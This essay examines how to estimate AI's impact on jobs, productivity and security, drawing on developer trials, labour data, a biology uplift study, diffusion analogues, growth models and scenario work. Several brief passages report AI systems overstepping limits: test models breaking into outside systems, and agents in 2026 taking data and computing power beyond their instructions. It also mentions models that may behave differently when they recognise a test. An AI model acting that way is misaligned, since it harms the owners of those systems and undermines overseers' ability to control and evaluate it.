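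Whether AI saves time depends heavily on its reliability. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour by hand, and prompting an AI and checking its work takes 30 minutes. If the result is unusable, the developer starts again by hand. With a 40% chance of a usable result, the task takes an average of 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 66 minutes, so using AI is slower. With an 80% chance, the average is 42 minutes. In this example, AI saves time once it succeeds in more than half of attempts, so a slowdown in early 2025 is weak evidence about the effect of a more reliable system.

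METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later trial: 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial: 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

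Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low.

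The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks developers submit, but the trial doesn't measure AI's effect on the tasks they withhold. As AI improves, the results of such trials will matter more, but the trials will be harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without AI.

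Surveys avoid that difficulty but rely on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. By their median estimates, AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. The two can differ because AI greatly speeds up some low-value work. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week, even though the project had little need for one.

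Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Respondents estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when the earlier trial measured a slowdown. Most of them were not the developers in that trial and did different work, so their estimate could still be right, but those developers had been just as sure that AI was helping them.

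### Pay and hours in Denmark

Even a real gain in speed may not change anyone's pay or employment. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should have an early effect, such as accounting, customer support and software development.

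Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings and hours between chatbot users and similar people who did not use them. They attributed any difference to chatbot use, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. The estimated effects on both earnings and hours were close to zero, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 2%, even for people who used chatbots every day.

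The work itself had changed more. Where employers encouraged workers to use chatbots and provided both the chatbots and training, 93% of workers had tried one at work, 28% used one daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new duties, such as checking what the AI wrote.

The Danish result is strong evidence about pay and hours but weak evidence about output, because someone who finishes a report early and starts another works the same hours and, at least for a while, earns the same pay. The comparison would also miss any effect that reached users and non-users equally. If chatbots made marketing copy cheaper everywhere, for example, copywriters who had never used one might earn less too. The records end in December 2024, before agents could do days of work alone.

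### Young workers in the United States

More recent American data give some reason for concern about people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026, and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do or help with.

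Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

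The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Total employment in the sample still grew by about 6%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes higher borrowing costs a less likely explanation.

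Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had not reduced their young staff any more than other firms had. This is the best evidence against blaming AI, but it does not settle whether AI caused the American decline. The American data extend 18 months further, and employers might stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, even if they don't use it yet. Comparing American firms that have adopted AI with those that have not would help, but firms choose whether to adopt it, and those that do may already have been growing faster.

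### Layoffs and the November jobs report

Layoff counts, which often make the headlines, would miss most of such an effect, because a company can't lay off someone it never hired. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI, compared with 319,000 construction jobs building data centres. According to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), the layoffs go back to May 2023, and only about 1,200 came in October 2026.

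Subtracting one figure from the other does not give AI's net effect on jobs. The first figure depends on the reasons companies choose to give, and "we are adopting AI" may please investors more than "sales are falling". The construction jobs will last only until construction is finished.

National statistics are too coarse to show how AI is affecting employment. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. But unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The economists quoted by Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, pointed to an ageing workforce and lower immigration. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. When fewer people are looking for work, hiring can stall while unemployment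 falls, with or without any effect from AI.

The layoffs blamed on AI average about 5,000 a month. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the government had just lowered its figures for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs, almost eight times the number of those layoffs in two average months. Layoffs on that scale could not show up in the headline figures.

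Goldman's analysts still expect a wave of AI layoffs, which they describe as delayed. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the present market, with little hiring and little firing, to last one more year. This nearly gives the forecast a date, without which a forecast of delay is hard to refute.

### The case for slow diffusion

None of these studies could observe advanced AI, so they leave open how quickly it would spread, a process economists call diffusion. The best-known case that diffusion will be slow is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". People who hold this view doubt that AGI will change the economy soon after it is built, even if they accept that it will be built soon.

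One reason is reliability. A company can use AI to draft advertisements even if some are bad, but in medicine someone first has to show over many cases that serious mistakes are rare, as in Utah's prescribing pilot. Regulators then have to approve the AI, and courts and insurers have to settle who pays when it fails. Public opposition could delay its use further.

Companies also have to reorganise. If AI can assess an insurance claim in a minute but a manager still has to sign each one on Friday, the customer waits just as long. To get the benefit, the insurer has to change who may approve claims, retrain people and rewrite its procedures. These changes cost money before they earn any, so measured productivity may stay flat or even fall at first and rise later. Economists call this a productivity J-curve, after its shape on a chart. The Danish results fit it well, since employers were investing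 in training and new duties while pay and hours stayed the same, but they would also fit a technology that never has a large effect.

On this view, chatbot sign-ups are a poor measure of diffusion. Even in the most supportive Danish workplaces, where nearly all workers had tried a chatbot, fewer than a third used one daily.

### The case for fast diffusion

Those who expect fast diffusion reply that factories had to install new machines to use electricity, whereas a company can give millions of customers a better model overnight. Competition also puts pressure on firms to adopt AI quickly, because if one law firm uses it to halve its prices, its rivals can't spend ten years reorganising. Governments may feel similar pressure if a rival state adopts AI first.

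More importantly, they argue that advanced AI could itself remove many of the obstacles. Companies today need consultants and programmers to fit AI into their work. A system as capable as those people could study a company's procedures, write the connecting software, train the staff and learn from its mistakes on the job. Productivity studies of chatbots would then be a poor guide to its impact, because a chatbot cannot do any of this unaided.

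Supporters of slow diffusion can answer that some delays aren't caused by a lack of intelligence. A two-year clinical trial takes two years even if a highly capable system designed it. Robots and power stations take time to build, and a trade union may object to a plan because it understands what the plan would do. The other side can respond that AI might find ways to need fewer trials, and that much valuable work doesn't require clinical trials or new physical infrastructure.

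Sarma and colleagues doubt that present evidence can settle this. Rapid adoption suggests that the barriers are low, but slow diffusion and the early part of a J-curve would both explain the lack of a clear effect on the economy. Each side may be able to explain any result, so each should say in advance what evidence would count against its view.

The fairest test of how quickly AI spreads is lightly regulated work that people do entirely on computers, such as market research or software for small businesses. Suppose AI becomes able to do nearly all of that work reliably and cheaply. If prices, output and staffing in those fields have hardly changed three years later, the case for fast diffusion is much weaker, because neither heavy regulation nor physical work could explain the delay. If those fields change within a year or two, reorganising work is a much smaller obstacle than Narayanan,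 Kapoor and those who agree with them expect. If the change then reaches banks and hospitals almost as quickly, regulation is also a smaller obstacle than they expect.

Change seems most likely to be fast in the first group and slow in the second. In that case, a single date for "the impact of AI" would mislead people in both.

### Effects that come before wide deployment

Some of AI's effects don't depend on many people using it. AI has to help millions of people to raise a country's output by 1%, but it has to help only one attacker to damage a hospital's computer network. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 to break into the simulated Zero Energy network. At that price, governments would not be the only ones able to afford such attacks.

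Keeping a dangerous model private reduces this risk but does not remove it. Someone may steal the model, or a competitor may build an equally capable one and release it. A model may also cause harm during testing, as happened when Anthropic's tests led to break-ins to outside systems.

But a new capability does not always make people less safe. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking whether it changes the balance between attackers and defenders. If a hospital's security team gets the model before attackers do and uses it to find and repair weaknesses, the same capability may prevent attacks.

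The three events can overlap, and the economy can react before a capability exists. Companies are building data centres for AI they expect to need, and construction workers earn wages from this even if the expectation proves wrong. New systems could also speed up research inside an AI company for months while outsiders see no new product and no change in any statistic.

For this reason, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments base security measures on what AI can do and employment policy on the effects they observe. Waiting for evidence of effects on employment makes sense only if those effects develop more slowly than governments can respond. If AI displaces an occupation in one year and a retraining programme takes three years to produce its first graduates, a government that waits for job losses before starting the programme will help those workers at least two years too late.

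## Inferring the impact of advanced AI from adjacent technologies

A government that wants to prepare before the effects of advanced AI appear needs an estimate of those effects. A common argument about where the estimate must come from runs as follows:

1. Nobody has observed the effects of widely deployed advanced AI.
2. An estimate of those effects needs observed evidence.
3. The nearest observed evidence comes from adjacent technologies, which are close enough to advanced AI to serve as evidence about it.
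4. Therefore we can infer the impact of advanced AI only from adjacent technologies.

Even if this is right, the inference might be worthless, because a good estimate also requires that the adjacent technology resemble advanced AI in the respects that matter. Before 1945, the nearest evidence about the effects of an atomic bomb came from ordinary bombs. They were a fair guide to blast damage but not to radiation sickness, which they do not cause.

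The adjacent technology may be a precursor, such as today's language models, or a complement, such as the chips and robots that advanced AI would work with. It may also be a historical analogue, such as electricity, whose spread might resemble that of AI.

### A biology trial with novices

Precursors seem the safest guide to the impact of advanced AI, because advanced AI will probably descend from them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners in a laboratory. This matters for security because skills useful in medicine could also help someone make a biological weapon.

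In summer 2025 the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work on five tasks. About half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI made no detectable difference, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

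The AI group did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, though these results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late stage has passed the earlier ones. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

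The implications for later models depend on why the AI of 2025 helped so little. One reason was that the models often gave wrong information on one of the harder tasks, and a better model would make fewer such errors. Another possible reason is that many participants did not know how to get good help. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People may learn to use the models better, although participants who used AI more in the trial did not perform better.

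A third obstacle was manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. A chatbot with more knowledge would not remove this obstacle, but one that could watch someone work and correct them might. We cannot tell from the trial how much each obstacle contributed, or therefore how much a better model would help.

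Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for newer systems. Their upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of training in AI. One new generation of models can overturn a null result, as when GPT-6 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

The trial also shows that a precursor's test scores can be misleading. Leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Specialists and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both the success rates and the benefit of AI.

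### Chips, energy and robots

Complementary technologies affect how much of advanced AI's potential people can use. Chips, for example, determine how many copies of a system can run and at what price. If the first advanced system costs $1,000 an hour to run, a company might use it to design a drug but not to answer customers' emails.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, better chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given job by a factor of about three. They conservatively estimate that these trends together make a fixed AI job four times cheaper every year. At that rate, our $1,000-an-hour system would cost about $1 an hour after five years. If only the chips improved, it would still cost about $130 an hour. The same AI could therefore have a small economic impact or a very large one, depending on how fast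 its complements improve.

Energy can limit AI even when chips are cheap. Stanford University cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 50 million kilowatt-hours, as much as 4,500 average American homes use in a year. It puts a ChatGPT query at about two watt-hours. At 200 million queries a day, answering them for about four months would use as much electricity as the training did.

Widespread use of advanced AI could need far more electricity. If an AI doing one person's job drew one kilowatt, 100 million of them would need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. If each drew ten watts, they would need one gigawatt, the output of one large power station. Nobody knows which figure is closer because advanced AI doesn't exist yet.

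Robots determine how far AI can affect physical work. Imagine a house that costs $300,000 to build, of which $60,000 pays for design, management and paperwork. Without robots, AI that did all of this for free would reduce the cost by only a fifth, to $240,000. If robots also halved the cost of the physical work and materials, the house would cost $120,000.

AI can also change its complements. An advanced system might design better robots or find ways to use less electricity, so today's limits do not determine how large its impact could eventually be. They are better evidence about the first few years, because factories and power stations take time to build even if AI designs them.

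### Electric motors and driverless cars

Stanford University compares AI's potential importance to that of electricity and the internet, but the two imply very different timelines. Electricity's delay of two to four decades in American manufacturing was largely due to how factories were built.

Before electrification, one large steam engine typically drove all of a factory's machines through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which brought only modest savings. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand along a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Rebuilding was expensive, and an owner with a working factory had good reason to wait until it wore out.

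Driverless cars are a more recent case of delay. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile race through the Mojave Desert. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in 2025, in one city, with a few cars and an employee in each.

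In 2026, people in some American and Chinese cities can pay for a driverless ride, but human drivers still do nearly all the world's driving. Progress with lorries has been similar. Stanford University describes a trial in which driverless lorries carried tyres for more than 50,000 long-haul miles between January and August 2024, roughly what one full-time driver would cover in that time. The review suggests that people would still drive the first and last miles of each journey.

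Early promises about driverless cars failed largely because a car that handles ordinary traffic may still fail in rare situations, and one failure can kill someone. Most of the delay came from making the technology good enough. Companies then had to win permission, build fleets and test the cars in each new city. Only this later delay is relevant to predicting the spread of advanced AI, since advanced AI by definition already has the necessary skill.

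### An effect in 2032 or in 2070

The table applies the delay from each comparison to a scenario in which advanced AI exists in 2030 and people start adopting it immediately. The two-year figure for software is an assumption based on how quickly people take up a popular program.

| Comparison | What the delay measures | Delay | Date for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-spreading software | Release to wide effect | 2 years | 2032 |
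| Driverless cars | Successful long-distance demonstration to first public service | 15 years | 2045 |
| Electrification | First adoption in factories to productivity gains | 20–40 years | 2050–2070 |

All three rows start from the same date and technology, so the difference of up to 38 years comes only from the choice of comparison. Better forecasts of when advanced AI will exist would not reduce this difference.

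Averaging the two dates would lead a government to prepare for a year that neither comparison supports. The midpoint between 2032 and 2060 (the middle of the range for electrification) is 2046. By then, most of AI's effects will be old if it spreads like software, but will hardly have begun if it spreads like electricity.

Researchers' expectations cover most of this range. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of dramatically faster global technological progress at 20% two years after machines could do every task, and at 80% thirty years after. These medians were the same in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, despite rapid progress in AI between 2016 and 2023.

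One way to defend a comparison is to check whether the cause of the earlier delay is still present. Electrification was slow partly because factory owners had to replace buildings and machinery. A law firm already has the computers it would need for advanced AI, but it would still have to change who checks documents, who answers for mistakes and how it charges clients, much as factory owners had to reorganise their work. Its delay should therefore be shorter than electrification's. A builder who needs robots would have to both acquire equipment and reorganise, so the builder's delay could be nearly as long as electrification's.

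The comparison should also fit what has already happened. ChatGPT gained users as quickly as fast-spreading software would, yet two years later the Danish records showed no clear effect on pay or hours. Economic effects did not follow as quickly as sign-ups for chatbots. They could for advanced AI if it can do the reorganising itself, which is the central question in the debate over diffusion.

It also helps to choose the comparison technology before calculating the date, because forecasters can otherwise pick one that matches the speed of transition they already expect, whether slow or fast. If they state in advance which causes of delay matter, others can check whether those causes are present and more easily criticise the choice.

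### What physical theory can settle

If another method works, we don't have to infer the impact of advanced AI from adjacent technologies alone. Theory is the most promising candidate, and it has anticipated new technologies before. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) recounts that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours, Leo Szilard had the key idea for a nuclear chain reaction. No one had seen such a reaction, but physics gave Szilard a reason to think it was possible. However, he could not have used physics to predict how nuclear weapons would change relations between countries.

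Theory has a similar strength and weakness for AI. Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any intelligent system. Information cannot travel faster than light, some problems have no general method of solution, and experiments on living things take time. Because these limits don't depend on analogy, they hold even if advanced AI resembles nothing that exists.

Most physical limits are too loose to help much in predicting AI's impact. Landauer's principle, for example, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the minimum energy for the whole training run would be about 16 kilowatt-hours. The training run actually used an estimated 50 million kilowatt-hours, about three million times more. The limit therefore allows enormous improvements in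 efficiency, but we can't infer from it whether engineers will achieve them.

The mathematical theory of intelligence has the same gap. It includes an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones and updates those weights as it learns. No agent can do better on average across all these environments. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, and we can infer little from it about what a real system could do. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from the known limits whether superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate.

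### A century of progress in a decade

Growth models promise something closer to an estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They use the formula

*g* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. λ is set to 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some duplicate each other's work. β is set to 2.4, so progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas.

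Under this formula, technology eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which gives technological growth of 1.25% a year (0.75 / 2.4 × 4%). For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump about 22-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year, a total increase of about 620-fold over ten years. In what MacAskill and Moorhouse call their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Under the formula, this yields more than 300 years of progress.

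This calculation is more precise than a comparison with electricity, but it still depends on an analogy. The values of λ and β are estimated from human research between 1930 and 2015. Over roughly that period, the effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold. The model assumes that the same relationship will hold when AI does the research and the effective number of researchers grows ten-million-fold.

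In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an alternative formula in which the rate of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. This might happen if experiments had to be run in sequence, so that extra researchers soon had little to do but wait for results. They set the logarithmic curve so that a small increase in effort today has the same effect as under the original formula. If ideas did not become harder to find, multiplying effort by ten million would make progress nearly 180,000 times as fast under the original formula and about 13 times as fast under the logarithmic one. They concede that the logarithmic formula leaves no clear case for a century of progress in a decade, especially once ideas also become harder to find.

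Their main reply to the problem of slow experiments is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance enough to make up for slower fields. AI could also use simulations or design far better experiments. They also point to AlphaFold, estimating that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what it did in one. AlphaFold is a precursor, so this part of their case also depends on adjacent technology. It succeeded in a field with a large stock of experimental results to learn from, which many fields lack.

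Even the history of human research may be a poor guide to AI that improves itself. Genewein and colleagues note that such self-improvement has no historical precedent to which forecasters could fit a model. Forecasters can use a growth model to work out what follows from a given relationship between effort and progress, but they still have to find that relationship in past data or assume it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also use history less quantitatively, by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People and institutions would not think any faster, so they would make worse decisions. The thought experiment identifies an effect to prepare for if progress speeds up, though it does not show that it will. The effect would be much the same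 at five times the normal speed as at ten.

### Scenarios and investment

A scenario can describe an impact without estimating its size or likelihood. To build a set of scenarios, Kilian and colleagues listed 14 aspects of AI's future, such as how fast it progresses and who controls it. Each aspect had three or four possible states, which gave more than 15 million combinations. They removed combinations with inconsistent pairs of states and used a computer to group the rest into four scenarios. These ranged from slow progress in an isolationist world to a sudden leap by a secret programme during an arms race.

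Seventy-nine people with knowledge of AI or its risks rated how likely general AI was to arrive in each of three periods. The average rating was 42% for within 20 years, 66% for 20 to 40 years and 43% for more than 40 years. These outcomes exclude one another, yet the ratings add up to 151%, so they cannot be probabilities and show only that the respondents thought the middle period the most likely. For the two middle scenarios, that period put the arrival of advanced AI between about 2042 and 2062, later than most forecasts made in 2026.

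Even without the ratings, the scenarios would have relied on analogy, because a scenario needs precedents to seem plausible enough to plan for. Kilian and colleagues supported their concern about automated decisions with the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. To show that AI might seek resources nobody told it to seek, they cited an experiment in which AI players in a game of hide-and-seek learned to hoard objects.

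Investment is another possible source of estimates, because companies lose money if they misjudge the impact. Large technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure (Sarma et al.). By comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. The present spending shows that the companies expect AI to be very valuable, or at least fear what would happen if a rival built it first. But the biggest spenders are often the ones making the boldest predictions, so their spending is not independent confirmation of those predictions. The companies also most likely based their expectations on the performance and sales of existing AI.

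None of these methods estimates the size or date of AI's impact without using evidence from something that already exists. But physical theory can rule some things out, and reasoning about a scenario can reveal a danger with no close precedent. It is therefore nearly right to say that we can infer the size and date of AI's impact only from what already exists, but too strong to say the same of its limits and possibilities.

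### Effects that people can already observe

Another objection is that advanced AI already exists under some definitions, so people can observe its impact directly. If chatbots were AGI in 2023, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued, the Danish pay records measure the impact of AGI.

However, changing the label adds no evidence. The Danish records show how the chatbots of 2024 affected pay and hours. A system that could do most jobs as well as a skilled person would differ from those chatbots in the ability that matters for employment.

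The objection is stronger for particular abilities. AI already finds serious flaws in software, and Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which it found nearly a thousand in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Forecasters don't need an analogy to know that AI can do this, but they still need to know how attackers and defenders will respond when everyone can afford it.

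That may happen even if AI gains no new abilities. At Genewein and colleagues' estimated rate of cost reduction, an AI job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Part of the future impact would then come from abilities that people can test now. Those tests give direct evidence about the abilities, but not about what millions of people would do with them. Genewein and colleagues use a historical analogue, the industrialisation of manual work, to describe the wider result.

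### The UK government's 2023 paper

After consultation with more than 50 experts, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* described the most capable models of October 2023 and what might follow by 2030. Its attempt to infer AI's future from existing models can now be partly checked.

| Subject | The paper in October 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Often got stuck in loops; needed substantial research to go beyond basic tasks | Dozens of agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days |
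| Mathematics | Models sometimes failed very simple problems; GPT-4 scored in the bottom 20% in a school competition | OpenAI's AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems |
| Training text | Demand might exceed the supply of high-quality text by 2026 | Progress has continued, partly with data that AI generates |
| Open models | Most of the experts expected them not to catch up with the leading companies | The best are still some months behind |
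| Arrival of AGI | Experts' dates ran from 2025 to 2070, and some said never | People still disagree about whether it has arrived |

The UK government's descriptions of agents and mathematics were accurate when published but outdated within three years, because they described weaknesses that developers were already trying to fix. The expectation about open models has held up longer because it was based on computing costs and each group's funding, which change more slowly than a model's skills. The experts' dates for AGI have also held up, but only because almost no outcome could have contradicted them.

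The possible shortage of text shows how a correct observation about a complement can mislead. Genewein and colleagues still expect developers to run out of high-quality human text later this decade. But developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers and on AI-generated data, which the UK government had mentioned as a possibility. A reader who treated the supply of text as a firm limit would have expected progress to slow by now.

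The paper also described five scenarios for 2030, with the warning that "Scenarios are not predictions." In one, highly autonomous agents from open-source developers appear in the late 2020s and cause damage by taking data and computing power to reach their goals. The agent incidents of 2026 resemble this, although those agents came from leading companies. In another, a large company launches a system that it calls AGI, and evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves differently because it recognises a test. Evaluators already had that problem in 2026, the year OpenAI's president said he personally believed the company had reached AGI.

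Events have therefore combined parts of scenarios that the paper kept separate. A ministry would have been ready for them if it had prepared for any developer's agents to exceed their instructions, but would have watched the wrong developers if it had prepared only for dangerous open-source agents.

The "AI disappoints" scenario has been least accurate about capability. In it, AI in 2030 still struggles with multi-step tasks and needs close supervision. The scenario also describes companies whose data and staff are not ready for AI, and a public whose lives have changed little. Those parts could still come true with much more capable systems, because they depend on how organisations change as well as on what AI can do.
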